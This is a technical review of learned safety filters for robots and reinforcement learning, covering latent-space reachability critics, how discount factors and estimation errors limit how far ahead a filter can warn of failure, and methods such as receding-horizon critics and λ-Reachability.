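For many failures, nobody can write a formula for how close a system is to failing. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) considers a robot arm that should pick up an open bag without spilling its contents. A person can recognise a spill in a picture, but a formula for how close the bag is to spilling would have to account for the bag's shape, how the arm grips it and how everything inside moves.

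The latent safety filter uses a world model, trained on recorded images and actions to predict what an action will lead to. An encoder compresses the camera images into a short list of numbers called a latent state. A second component predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. A classifier trained on images with failure labels then computes the safety signal from the latent state.

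The critic and the recovery policy learn inside this model. Starting from an encoded observation, the world model predicts the results of different actions. Training then uses the discounted reachability equation to update the critic, treating the predicted steps as if they had been recorded. The robot can therefore practise avoiding a spill many times without spilling anything, although the original data must include some spills for the classifier to learn from.

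At run time, the filter encodes the current images and predicts the latent state that the proposed action would produce. If the critic's value for that state indicates unavoidable failure, the filter hands control to the recovery policy. On the physical robot, Nakamura and colleagues occasionally saw one or two sweets fall out of the bag, which they attribute largely to the cameras' limited view into it.

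Using the classifier loses much of the advantage of a graded signal. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) note in *AnySafe* that the failure labels are binary and don't measure how near a state is to failure. Suppose the signal is 1 for a failure and −1 for everything else, and a deterministic system will fail in k steps. The discounted equation then gives V = 2γᵏ − 1. A failure-probability critic gives γᵏ for the same state, so a reachability veto at 0 is identical to a failure-probability veto at 0.5. The maximum therefore adds nothing in this case, although the world model still lets the critic learn from images and imagined actions.

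Agrawal and colleagues restore a graded signal by measuring how similar the current latent state is to that of an image showing the failure. During training, they treat any image in the data as a possible failure, so a user can later specify a new constraint with a picture, for example of objects swept into a forbidden part of a table, without retraining the filter. They also calibrate the similarity threshold on labelled pairs of images so that it detects a chosen share of failures. This detection rate is guaranteed only for the similarity measure, but the filter applies the same threshold to the critic's value, assuming that the critic's own errors are small.

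### Correcting actions instead of replacing them

These latent filters switch fully from the task policy to the recovery policy. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* that such abrupt changes can undermine task performance, and they propose smoother filtering. For systems with a measured safety signal, the filter in Kim and Kim's *Deep QP Safety Filter* (2026) learns both the critic's value and how each action would change it, and uses these to make small corrections.

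The method assumes that an action has a linear effect on the system's motion, as a motor's force does on acceleration. The value's rate of change is then a linear function of the action. One network learns the value and another learns this function, using only recorded steps and no model of the system.

The filter looks for the action closest to the proposed one that keeps the value from rising too fast. The maximum permitted rate is α times the remaining margin, where the user sets α. With α = 0.5 per second, a car with a margin of 4 metres may lose at most 2 metres of it per second, and one with a margin of 1 metre at most half a metre per second. The car therefore slows down gradually as it nears the limit. Finding this action is a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly, and the method is named after it. If no action keeps the value within the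 permitted rate, the filter takes the one that the network predicts will lower the danger fastest.

Kim and Kim prove that each network's update is a contraction while the other network stays fixed. In practice both networks change at once, and slowly updated target networks only approximate the condition in the proof. Kim and Kim's training schedule corresponds to raising the per-step γ from about 0.905 to 0.9999.

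In the first test, a mass pushed along a line had to stay within 1.4 units of the centre, and the learned safe region matched the analytic one for sampling intervals from 0.1 down to 0.005 seconds. Kim and Kim then used the filter while a task policy learned to control two unstable simulated systems, a double pendulum on a cart and a one-legged robot called Hopper. The rewards favoured movements that made failure more likely. The filtered policies learned faster, earned more reward and failed less often than an unfiltered learner, two other safe-learning methods and a version of the same filter that switched abruptly.

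The last comparison is the most informative because it tests the smooth correction with the rest of the method in place. The paper presents these results only as learning curves, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. In a separate check of a million filtering decisions per system, the filter always found an action within its limit on the three simpler systems. On Hopper, whose foot strikes the ground and breaks the assumption of smooth motion, the filter found no such action in 0.2343% of decisions and used its fallback.

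## How many steps ahead does a discounted critic see?

Discounting limits how early a filter can act, even when its critic makes no errors. Suppose an action will lead to a violation in exactly k steps with probability p, and otherwise never. An exact failure-probability critic gives this action the value p · γᵏ, and the filter rejects it if the value exceeds the veto threshold ε. Solving p · γᵏ > ε for k gives

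k < ln(ε/p) / ln γ

The effective horizon is the largest whole number k that satisfies this condition. It depends on the discount factor, the threshold, and how likely the violation is.

Srinivasan and colleagues ran SQRL with a default discount factor of 0.7 and a default threshold of 0.1. For a certain violation, the formula gives ln 0.1 / ln 0.7 = 6.5, so the filter can reject an action up to 6 steps before the violation. At 7 steps, the value is 0.7⁷ = 0.082, which is below the threshold. The filter can reject an action at most 4 steps ahead if the violation has a probability of 50%, and only 1 step ahead if the probability is 20%. Below about 14%, it never intervenes, even if the violation would come at the next step.

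A common rule of thumb puts the horizon at 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is the average length of the future if discounting is treated as a 1 − γ chance that the future ends at each step. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) defines its filter's effective horizon this way. With γ = 0.7 the rule gives 3.3 steps, about half the horizon that SQRL's threshold gives for a violation that is certain to happen.

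The two figures differ because the rule ignores the threshold. When γ is close to 1, a violation that is sure to happen 1/(1 − γ) steps away has a value of about 0.37, so the rule fits a filter with a threshold of 0.37. The horizon is 2.3 times as long as the rule gives at a threshold of 0.1, and 4.6 times as long at 0.01. It is shorter for less likely violations.

The horizons below follow from the formula and are not published results. The SQRL settings come from Srinivasan and colleagues, and the other rows are illustrations.

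| Setting | γ | ε | 1/(1 − γ) | Steps of warning, certain violation | Steps of warning, 50% violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQRL, default | 0.7 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 6 | 4 |
| SQRL, navigation | 0.65 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 5 | 3 |
| SQRL, navigation, low threshold | 0.65 | 0.05 | 2.9 | 6 | 5 |
| SQRL, navigation, high threshold | 0.65 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 3 | 2 |
| Illustration | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Illustration | 0.85 | 0.25 | 6.7 | 8 | 4 |
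| Illustration | 0.99 | 0.1 | 100 | 229 | 160 |

SQRL's horizons are short compared with its episodes, which lasted up to 30 steps in the navigation task, 100 for the hand turning a cube and 500 for the four-legged robot.

The table also complicates the interpretation of SQRL's experiment, in which the agent crossed a bridge between two lava pits at a threshold of 0.2 but not at 0.05. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the threshold as a maximum failure probability, but it affects both how much risk the filter accepts and how far ahead it can act. With the discount factor they list for that task, raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.2 cuts the warning of a certain fall from 6 steps to 3.

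### What the horizon has to cover

Lowering the threshold is a poor way to lengthen a short horizon. Halving the threshold adds about 2 steps of warning when γ = 0.7 and 69 steps when γ = 0.99. Getting 50 steps of warning with γ = 0.7 requires a threshold below 0.00000002, and no neural network is that precise. Raising γ to 0.955 gives the same 50 steps with a threshold of 0.1.

The formula gives the horizon in decision steps, so its length in seconds depends on how often the car decides. Six steps cover 3 seconds for a car that decides every half second, but only 0.3 seconds for one that decides every twentieth of a second. To keep the 3-second horizon, the faster car would need a γ of about 0.965 instead of 0.7.

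How much warning a filter needs depends on the system and on what the critic assumes about later actions. For example, a car is 12 metres from a wall and moving at 10 m/s, and its policy proposes driving on for half a second. Even if the car then brakes fully, it will hit the wall three steps after the decision. A critic that assumes full braking after the proposed action gives that action a value of γ³. With γ = 0.7, the value is 0.343, and a filter with a threshold of 0.1 rejects the action. With γ = 0.5, the value is 0.125, and a filter with a threshold of 0.15 lets the car drive into a position from which it cannot stop before the wall.

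Higher speeds need longer horizons. At 20 m/s the car needs 40 metres to stop. If it drives on until it is 39.9 metres from the wall and then brakes, it hits the wall nine steps after the decision to drive on. With γ = 0.7, the value of driving on is 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04, so even that filter allows it. The impact is at only 1 m/s, but the same filter would also let the car drive on to 34.5 metres before braking, and it would then hit the wall at about 7 m/s.

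### Deep and shallow violations

For a discounted reachability critic, the horizon depends on the safety signal. Suppose the signal stays at −m for k steps, where m is the safe margin, and the system then enters a violation of depth d. The violating state has the value d. One step earlier, the discounted equation gives

V = (1 − γ) · (−m) + γ · d = −m + (m + d) · γ

With each further step back, the distance between V and −m shrinks by another factor of γ. For a state k steps before the violation this gives

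V = −m + (m + d) · γᵏ

With the usual veto threshold of 0, the filter intervenes k steps before a violation only if γᵏ is greater than m/(m + d), where m is the margin and d is the depth of the violation. At γ = 0.99, it intervenes up to 68 steps ahead if the violation is as deep as the margin. The horizon falls to 9 steps if the violation is a tenth as deep as the margin and grows to 238 if it is ten times as deep.

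The same critic can therefore give early warning of a serious violation and almost none of a slight one. At γ = 0.9, for example, a violation a tenth as deep as the margin triggers no veto even one step ahead. This difference may be reasonable if depth measures harm, as it might for a robot that strays into a restricted area. It is dangerous if even a slight violation is catastrophic, as when a car rolls just past the edge of a cliff.

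In most real systems the margin shrinks as danger approaches, so later states pull the value down less, but this often corrects the value only partly. The doomed car 9 metres from the stop line had a value of −0.75 at γ = 0.9, and its value does not turn positive until one step later, when the car is 4.6 metres from the line.

A designer can lengthen the horizon by changing the signal or the threshold. Because only the ratio of d to m matters, capping the signal in very safe states reduces m and makes the filter veto earlier. The designer can also set the threshold below 0. Suppose the margin is 1 metre, the violation is 10 centimetres deep and γ is 0.99. Moving the threshold from 0 to −0.5 extends the horizon from 9 steps to 78. But the filter then rejects every action that leads to a state less than half a metre from a violation, even if the system would have stayed safe forever from that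 state.

### Keeping the sign right at any distance

The reachability horizon is short because the equation averages the distant violation with the safe margins before it. Discounting the signal itself, an idea that goes back to Akametalu and colleagues, can avoid this averaging. In its simplest form, the equation becomes

V(s) = max{ℓ(s), γ · V(s′)}

A violation of depth d that is k steps away now gives the value d · γᵏ. This value shrinks as k grows but stays positive, so a threshold of exactly 0 separates states that lead to a violation from those that do not. The equation is also a contraction.

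However, this version loses the margin on the safe side. A car that stays parked 20 metres before the line forever has a value of 0, the only solution of V = max{−20, 0.9 · V}, and so does a car parked 1 metre before the line. The critic can no longer rank these states, and any positive error makes the filter treat a parked car as doomed.

A practical filter would need a threshold slightly above 0 to tolerate such errors, and this makes the horizon finite again. If the threshold is e, the filter intervenes only while d · γᵏ exceeds e, which is the condition for a failure-probability critic with d in place of p. For a violation of depth 0.1, a threshold of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the horizon is 229 steps, compared with only 9 under the averaging equation when the margin is 1. The longer horizon depends on the critic being accurate enough to distinguish 0.01 from 0.

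The alternative that Solanki and colleagues propose, which penalises only violating states, has the same weakness.

### Why designers keep the discount low

Designers could lengthen the horizon by setting γ close to 1, but early failure-probability critics deliberately used much lower values. In SQRL, the discount limits how far back in time a failure affects the estimates. Srinivasan and colleagues treat γ and the threshold as task-specific and recommend tuning both during pre-training, because trying out values on the real task would be unsafe.

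Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted Recovery RL's pre-trained critic for their navigation tasks at several values of the discount factor γ. As γ rose, the estimated danger increased more gradually towards the obstacles, so it carried more information about violations further ahead. When γ was too high, large values spread across the whole space and made it hard to tell safe states from unsafe ones.

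This may be partly because the examples for these tasks came from steering the agent into the nearest obstacle, so every state in them led to a violation. If a critic learned the value of that behaviour with γ = 0.99, a state 3 steps from an obstacle would have a value of 0.97 and one 30 steps away a value of 0.74. Any ordinary threshold would reject actions in both. With γ = 0.7, the values are 0.34 and 0.00002, and the filter intervenes only near the obstacle. A low discount factor thus masks the effect of training on reckless behaviour. The critic in effect measures how close the agent is to danger rather than how likely a careful agent is to fail.

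Unavoidable risk also limits how high γ can go. If the robot with a 1% chance of falling per step faces that risk whatever it does, increasing γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the value of every action from 0.083 to about 0.5. A filter with a threshold of 0.1 would then reject every action, even though none is safer than the others. The values stay below the threshold only if γ is below about 0.917, which limits the filter to at most 26 steps of warning before a certain fall. A longer horizon would require a higher threshold or a robot that falls less often.

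A low discount factor also makes the threshold easier to choose. With γ = 0.7, thresholds between 0.05 and 0.35 give a horizon of 2 to 8 steps for a violation that is certain to happen. With γ = 0.99, the same range gives 104 to 298 steps. This may partly explain why Recovery RL was fairly insensitive to the threshold in a block-extraction task. When Thananjeyan and colleagues varied the threshold with γ fixed, the method still completed the task with relatively few violations over a range of values.

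An appendix to the paper describes another way to look further ahead. A learned model of the system could predict one or more steps into the future, and the filter could apply the critic to the predicted states and actions. With an accurate model, a 10-step prediction would add 10 steps to the critic's horizon without raising γ. However, the filter would then have to run a simulation at each decision, which a safety critic was meant to avoid.

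### A high discount factor in Dyna-SAuR

Dyna-SAuR, a filter by Eisele and colleagues, uses γ = 0.99 and trains its filter policy inside a world model. Seven neural networks learn to predict the result of each action, and the method treats the model as unreliable where their predictions disagree too much. In each state, the filter policy sets a boundary between permitted and forbidden actions, and the filter moves any forbidden action to the nearest permitted one.

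The filter policy earns a reward of 1 for every step in which the system stays safe and the model reliable. Leaving this region ends the simulated run and costs 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99. If the run ends after T steps, the total discounted reward is

(1 − 2γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

Multiplying this by −(1 − γ) gives 2γᵀ − 1, a danger score between −1 and 1. The score is identical to the value of a discounted reachability critic whose signal is 1 for a failure and −1 otherwise. The difference is that Eisele and colleagues translate it into time. If D is the average danger score, they show that the expected time to failure satisfies

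E[T] ≥ ln((1 + D)/2) / ln γ

The proof relies on the shape of γᵀ, which falls steeply at first and then flattens out as the time to failure T grows. For such a curve, the average of γᵀ is never lower than γ raised to the average T, so the average score gives a lower bound on the average time to failure. With γ = 0.99, a score of 0 guarantees an average of at least 69 steps before failure, and a score of −0.8 guarantees at least 229.

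This makes the score easier to interpret, but a long average time to failure does not rule out an early failure. If a system has a 10% chance of failing at the next step and otherwise never fails, its score is about −0.8, and the bound gives an average of at least 230 steps. The bound is correct because the true average is infinite, but one run in ten fails at the next step. The guarantee also requires an exact value, which a trained network only approximates.

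Eisele and colleagues tested the method with γ values of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.995 on CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart must reach a goal near the end of its track while balancing a pole. They ran 10 random seeds per value and found that γ had no significant effect on the final reward or the number of failures.

By the rule of thumb, the three discount factors correspond to horizons of 50, 100 and 200 steps. To choose practice states, Eisele and colleagues estimated that CartPole takes at most 10 to 50 steps to fail from a doomed state. All three horizons covered that range and were much longer than the ones in SQRL, so the result does not show that the discount factor is unimportant.

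Dyna-SAuR also has no veto threshold, which a distant failure might not reach. Its filter policy weighs expected reward against a small penalty for restricting the task policy. In CartPole, this penalty is at most 0.1, while a failure that is certain to occur in T steps lowers the expected reward by 2γᵀ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, such a failure outweighs the penalty up to 756 steps ahead, which is longer than the 500-step episodes. An exact value function would therefore favor avoiding any failure within the episode.

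Dyna-SAuR's overall results suggest that a high discount factor can work when the critic evaluates a policy that is good at staying safe. Under such a policy, γᵀ is close to 0 in safe states, so high danger values should not spread through them. On CartPole, Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure per seed while learning. On CartPole and Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than the three methods Eisele and colleagues compared it with. Its final reward was the highest of the safe methods on CartPole and level with the best of them on Walker, though a method without safety measures earned more on both.

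These failure counts leave out the initial data, which came from controllers running without safety constraints. Dyna-SAuR needed 30,000 recorded steps for CartPole and 4 million for Walker before safe learning could start. Eisele and colleagues gave the other methods the same amount of experience before counting their failures. Dyna-SAuR differs from Recovery RL in its data, filter and training as well as in γ, so the comparison can't show which difference prevents the spreading that Thananjeyan and colleagues saw.

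### Choosing the horizon directly

A critic can also have an explicit horizon. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train one to estimate the probability that a robot will fall within the next H steps. The horizon is "receding" because it moves forward in time with the robot.

Training an H-step critic works much like ordinary classification. After each run, the algorithm labels every state by whether the run failed within the next H steps. With H = 25, a fall at any of the next 25 steps gives the same label, and a later fall counts as no fall. A discounted critic needs a γ of about 0.913 to give 25 steps of warning, at a threshold of 0.1, before a fall that is certain to happen. If the fall has a probability of 50%, the warning shrinks to 17 steps, while an exact 25-step critic would output 0.5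 anywhere in its window.

The labels no longer depend on the critic's own estimate for the next state, but the algorithm needs a record of the steps that follow each state instead of only the next one. H must also be set in advance, and the critic does not predict anything more than H steps ahead.

Ju and colleagues also use discounting, but in a weaker form. They consider a distant failure a less reliable sign that the current state is dangerous, so they multiply the weight of a failure example by 0.95 for each step before the failure. An example 25 steps before the failure counts 0.28 times as much as one at the moment of failure. If every run from a state ends in a fall, the weighting doesn't change the best estimate. If half the runs end in a fall 25 steps later, the weighting alone lowers the estimated probability of a fall from 0.5 to about 0.22.

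Other choices raise the estimate. Four fifths of each training batch come from a store of unsafe examples, because falls become rare as the robot improves. The method also trains five critics and combines their outputs, giving more weight to the highest estimates of danger. The result is therefore a cautious danger score rather than a calibrated probability, so a threshold of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance of falling. Two other terms in the training objective encourage the critic's output to change smoothly over time and between similar states. Like Kim and Kim's filter, this one uses the score to make small corrections to the task policy's actions.

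Ju and colleagues tested horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps on a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that takes 50 actions a second. They trained on flat ground and tested on flat and uneven ground, with random errors in the actions or with pushes twice as strong as in training. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, was best or close to best in most conditions. With a horizon of 1 step, the robot failed more often under strong disturbances.

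Extending the horizon to 50 steps did not help further. The filter became too cautious, which lowered the reward and, in some conditions, the share of successful runs. Ju and colleagues attribute this to noisier labels and overfitting, since more can happen between a state and a fall one second later. Srinivasan and colleagues gave a similar reason for discounting, but distant falls are still hard to predict here even though the formula does not discount them.

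The evidence for 25 steps is limited. The comparison's results appear only as curves averaged over five seeds, and all of them come from simulation. The paper's list of settings gives a horizon of 5 steps, not the recommended 25, so it's unclear which value the main experiments used.

In a separate test, Ju and colleagues compared how early warnings came from their critic and from a predictor modelled on SafeFall, an earlier system for humanoid robots. SafeFall's method labels the first two thirds of a run as safe and, when the run ends in a fall, the last tenth of a second as unsafe. It treats the part in between as ambiguous and leaves it unlabelled. The figures below are averages under pushes of varying frequency.

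| Measure | Ground | Receding-horizon critic | SafeFall-style predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of warning before a fall | Flat | 30.0 | 12.1 |
| Steps of warning before a fall | Uneven | 24.8 | 16.8 |
| Failures missed | Flat | 8.0% | 16.8% |
| Failures missed | Uneven | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| False alarms | Flat | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| False alarms | Uneven | 6.1% | 1.3% |

On flat ground, the receding-horizon critic gave 0.6 seconds of warning instead of 0.24. It also missed fewer failures but raised more than four times as many false alarms. The warning times are averaged over only the failures that each predictor detected, so missed failures do not lower them.

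Ju and colleagues measured the rates of missed failures and false alarms over the last five steps of each episode, to be fair to SafeFall's shorter horizon. The rates are therefore little evidence of how reliable the critic is 25 steps ahead. The paper also reports overall accuracies of only 55% to 62% for the two predictors, which are hard to reconcile with such low error rates.

Ju and colleagues then used each predictor in a filter during training. The two filters performed about equally well when the robot's actions contained random errors. When the robot was pushed, the filter with the receding-horizon critic had more successful runs, especially on uneven ground. The earlier warning is a plausible reason, but the two predictors also differ in their labels and in whether they use several critics, so the result does not isolate the effect of the horizon.

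## How do estimation errors delay the warning?

The horizons calculated so far assume an exact critic. A trained critic always has some error, and if its estimates are too low, they cross the veto threshold later. With γ = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.1, an exact failure-probability critic can veto a certain violation 21 steps ahead. If every estimate is 0.1 too low, the filter reacts only when the true value exceeds 0.2, which is 15 steps ahead. If every estimate is 0.2 too low, the filter reacts 11 steps ahead.

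The figures below come from the effective-horizon formula, with the size of the underestimate added to the threshold of 0.1.

| Error in the critic's estimate | Certain violation, γ = 0.9 | 50% violation, γ = 0.9 | Certain violation, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 steps | 15 steps | 229 steps |
| 0.05 too low | 18 | 11 | 188 |
| 0.1 too low | 15 | 8 | 160 |
| 0.2 too low | 11 | 4 | 119 |

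The filter loses the most distant warnings first because discounting makes their values small. At γ = 0.9, a certain violation 20 steps away has a value of 0.12, so an underestimate of 0.03 is enough to hide it. A violation 3 steps away has a value of 0.73, and the filter would miss it only if the estimate were more than 0.6 too low. A critic can therefore look accurate when tested on states close to a violation and still give no early warning.

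Whether the lost steps matter depends on how many the system needs. The car approaching a wall at 20 m/s needed nine steps to stop. With γ = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.1, an exact critic leaves 12 steps to spare, and a critic that is 0.2 too low leaves two. A critic that is 0.3 too low first vetoes an action 8 steps before the impact, when the car can no longer stop.

An underestimate of 0.1 shortens the warning time by about 30%, and an underestimate of 0.2 shortens it by almost half. Raising the discount factor γ does not reduce these percentages.

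### Why the estimates come out too low

The calculation above used the same error at every distance, but bootstrapping tends to make errors grow with distance. Suppose each backup comes out 0.01 too low. The estimate one step before the violation is 0.01 too low, and the next backup inherits most of that error and adds its own. After k backups, the estimate is

γᵏ − 0.01 · (1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, the accumulated error cannot exceed 0.1, and the warning shrinks from 21 steps to 16. With γ = 0.99, the error can approach 1, and the warning shrinks from 229 steps to 59. A high discount factor lengthens the horizon of an exact critic, but small errors also accumulate over more steps.

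Early in training, the critic may not have learned about a distant failure. A one-step backup moves information back one step, so a state 21 steps before a crash keeps its initial estimate until after at least 21 updates in the right order. Training picks records at random and uses a slowly changing target network, so in practice it takes many more. A neural network can speed this up by generalising between similar states, but it can spread mistakes in the same way.

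Failures are also rare in the data. If one recorded step in 1,000 contains a violation, about 77% of random batches of 256 steps contain none. A critic that outputs 0 everywhere then has a very small average error but is useless as a filter. Ju and colleagues address this problem by keeping a separate store of unsafe examples.

Selecting the lowest estimate can turn random errors into a systematic underestimate. Suppose two actions both have a true value of 0.3, and the critic's error for each is either +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but there is a three in four chance that at least one of them is 0.2, so the lower of the two averages 0.25. With ten such actions, the estimate for the action that looks safest is almost always 0.2.

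Many of the earlier methods make this selection, including Sue and colleagues' training target and the recovery policy in Recovery RL. The filter does too, because it passes dangerous actions whose risk the critic underestimates and blocks those whose risk it overestimates. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the resulting underestimate becomes the training target for earlier states.

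Estimation errors matter more for danger than for reward. A policy can still improve with badly wrong reward estimates if they rank the actions correctly. But a safety limit or a filter's veto threshold is an absolute number, so even a small error can put the estimate on the wrong side of it.

### Measured underestimation

Researchers have measured the bias mostly in critics that estimate the total discounted cost of future violations. These critics guide policy training instead of vetoing individual actions, but they learn by the same kind of backup as failure-probability critics.

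Wu and colleagues tested SAC-Lag, which adds a cost limit to a standard off-policy algorithm. Such an algorithm learns from stored records, including those that earlier versions of the policy collected. At intervals during training, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes, averaged the discounted cost and compared it with the critic's estimate. In both tasks they show, the critic severely underestimated the cost and the policy did poorly at staying within the limit.

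Old data cannot be the only cause of underestimation, because underestimation also occurs in on-policy algorithms, which learn only from data that the current policy has just collected. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found consistent underestimation in two such algorithms, CPO and PID Lagrangian, using 1,000 episodes for each comparison.

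Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) studied navigation tasks in which a robot seldom touches a hazard in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*. Early in training, the critics underestimated the cost and the policies exceeded their cost limits. Changing how the robot explored barely affected the results. The researchers conclude that underestimation is the main bottleneck in tasks with rare costs.

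An untrained policy also makes more mistakes, so the timing alone does not prove that the low estimates caused the violations. Gao and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they changed the estimates. Their method, MICE, stores recently visited unsafe states and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. It reduces the extra cost when the critic's estimates rise above the costs measured in recent episodes. In four navigation tasks and four simulated locomotion tasks, MICE substantially reduced violations, with rewards similar to or better than those of the other methods. The bias moved close to zero in the tasks where they measured it.

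### Learning from longer stretches of experience

λ-Reachability, which Chen and colleagues developed for reachability critics, deals with the slow spread of information. Instead of looking one step ahead, each training target covers a stretch of recorded experience of random length:

y = max{ℓ₀, ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ₋₁, b}

Here ℓ₀ is the safety signal in the current state, ℓ₁ is the signal one step later, and so on. The algorithm chooses the length n by repeatedly deciding at random whether to go one step further, with probability λ each time. The average length is 1/(1 − λ), or 100 steps for λ = 0.99 and 2 steps for λ = 0.5. (In practice, the algorithm limits n to 200 steps or the end of the recording.)

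The last term, b, accounts for what happens after the stretch. With probability δⁿ, it is the critic's own estimate for the state n steps later. Otherwise it is a number too low to affect the maximum. For δ = 0.99 and a stretch of 100 steps, the target uses the critic's estimate only about 37% of the time, so mistakes in that estimate have less influence.

Suppose a robot falls 40 steps after the current state. A one-step method needs 40 successive backups to carry that information back to that state. With λ = 0.99, about two thirds of the random stretches contain the fall, so a single update can teach the critic about it. With λ = 0.95, about 13% contain it, and with λ = 0.5 practically none do.

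Chen and colleagues prove that the update is a contraction whenever δ is below 1, and that its solution approaches the true undiscounted value as λ approaches 1. By their proof, each round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most the average of δⁿ. With λ and δ both at 0.99 and no limit on n, that average is about 0.5, so each round is guaranteed to cut the largest error by about half, compared with 1% for the one-step discounted equation at γ = 0.99.

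When λ is 0, every stretch is one step long, and the average target matches the discounted reachability equation from earlier, with δ in place of γ. Comparing the full method with its λ = 0 version therefore shows how much of the method's advantage comes from the longer stretches.

### How much of the possible warning the critic delivers

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 37 joints. They first trained a walking policy, then disturbed the robot at the start of each episode and recorded what happened. The critic learned from these recordings to evaluate that policy. The first task was to stay balanced on flat ground, and the second added slopes and stairs. In the third, a ball flew at the robot every 3 to 5 seconds, and the robot had to avoid it without falling.

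The main measure, temporal recall, is the share of the possible warning time that the critic delivers. If a recording starts 50 steps before a fall and the critic's value first turns positive 11 steps before it, the temporal recall is 22%. The false-safe rate is the share of states leading to a violation that the critic classifies as safe. (Chen and colleagues call this the false positive rate.)

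| Method | Recall, flat | Recall, rough | Recall, ball | False-safe, flat | False-safe, rough | False-safe, ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.99 | 99.98% | 97.92% | 99.40% | 0.21% | 6.49% | 6.12% |
| λ = 0.95 | 99.97% | 96.43% | 98.63% | 0.38% | 9.23% | 9.15% |
| λ = 0.5 | 56.52% | 52.40% | 44.80% | 31.91% | 45.45% | 48.02% |
| λ = 0 | 26.39% | 21.97% | 23.85% | 47.42% | 60.17% | 59.63% |
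| One-step discounted baseline | 22.05% | 21.94% | 22.61% | 49.31% | 59.68% | 60.47% |
| Supervised learning | 99.99% | 99.35% | 99.72% | 0.09% | 2.71% | 2.05% |

The baseline gave about 22% of the possible warning time in all three tasks, and λ-Reachability gave 98% to almost 100%. The version with λ = 0 did about as badly as the baseline, so the longer stretches account for nearly all of the improvement. An average length of 20 steps was enough to produce most of it.

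A critic that always reported danger would also have a recall of 100% and a false-safe rate of 0%. The table doesn't include a false-alarm rate, but the critic's average squared error was 0.08 to 0.13, against 0.18 to 1.04 for the baseline. The paper's training curves show that the critic classified safe and unsafe states about as accurately as supervised learning. Both results make constant false alarms unlikely.

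Lowering δ makes the critic rely less on its own later estimates, but on flat ground, a δ of 0.5 raised the false-safe rate from 0.21% to 17.54%. Reducing the maximum stretch from 200 steps to 50 made little difference, probably because most violations in these recordings came soon after the disturbance.

The baseline had little chance to learn about distant falls. Training in simulation lasted only 2,000 updates, and every 10 updates the target network moved 5% of the way towards the current critic. This delayed each one-step backup by roughly 200 updates, so information could travel back only about 10 steps, apart from what the network generalised. The experiment shows that λ-Reachability learns much faster, but not how large the gap would be after long training. Chen and colleagues also trained each critic with a single random seed, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

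The labels can also be wrong, because Chen and colleagues assume that a robot that is safe at the end of a recording will stay safe. This is plausible for a well-trained walking policy. The supervised critic, which learned directly from these labels, had the best recall and false-safe rate in every simulated task. Chen and colleagues consider it impractical in general, because outside controlled experiments it is hard to divide experience into episodes that show everything that will follow. But where such recordings exist, these results give no reason to prefer bootstrapping.

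### Results on the physical robot

Chen and colleagues then trained critics in simulation for a 29-joint version of the G1 and applied them to recordings from the physical robot. People pushed the robot in the balance test and threw balls at it in the collision test, where a motion-capture system tracked the ball and the robot.

| Method | Recall, balance | Recall, collision | False-safe, balance | False-safe, collision |
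|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.99 | 80.91% | 73.59% | 20.31% | 30.54% |
| λ = 0.95 | 82.24% | 72.09% | 20.31% | 31.83% |
| λ = 0.5 | 84.26% | 48.78% | 18.77% | 48.35% |
| λ = 0 | 74.25% | 41.29% | 31.80% | 53.99% |
| One-step discounted baseline | 62.07% | 13.52% | 45.21% | 72.20% |
| Supervised learning | 84.42% | 79.63% | 19.92% | 23.21% |

For balance, the best λ was 0.5, with an average stretch of only 2 steps. Chen and colleagues suggest that long stretches train the critic to rely on a predictable future, and the robot's noisy joint sensors make its future hard to predict. Long stretches still helped in the ball task because the ball followed a smooth path that the cameras could track. Chen and colleagues recommend matching the average length to the usual time before a failure. But the evidence from the balance test is thin. Recall for λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.99 differed by about 3 percentage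 points, less than the variation between recordings, and λ = 0.99 had the smaller value error.

The comparison with the baseline is also harder to interpret on the robot than in simulation. Chen and colleagues added three terms to λ-Reachability's training objective for the robot, including one that directly rewards correct classification as safe or unsafe, but the baseline had none of them. The paper's list of settings suggests that the version with λ = 0 used these terms. If so, they may explain why it beat the baseline by 28 percentage points on collision recall even though the two solve essentially the same equation.

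Even the best version of λ-Reachability classified 31% of the states leading to a collision as safe. Chen and colleagues evaluated the critics only on recordings, without using them as filters. A filter would change the robot's behaviour and therefore the outcomes the critic has to predict.

### Overestimating danger on purpose

A designer can also push the critic's errors towards caution. A simple way is to train two critics from different random starting points and use the higher estimate. In the earlier example, where each estimate was equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, the higher of two independent estimates is 0.05 too high on average, which offsets the bias from choosing between two actions.

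Wu and colleagues generalise this to several critics. They use the average estimate plus k times the standard deviation, which measures how much the critics disagree. With two critics and k = 1, this equals the higher estimate. In their tests, a larger k generally lowered the cost, but too large a k reduced the reward. With k = 0, violations rose significantly, and in two of the navigation tasks the policy never learned to meet its limit.

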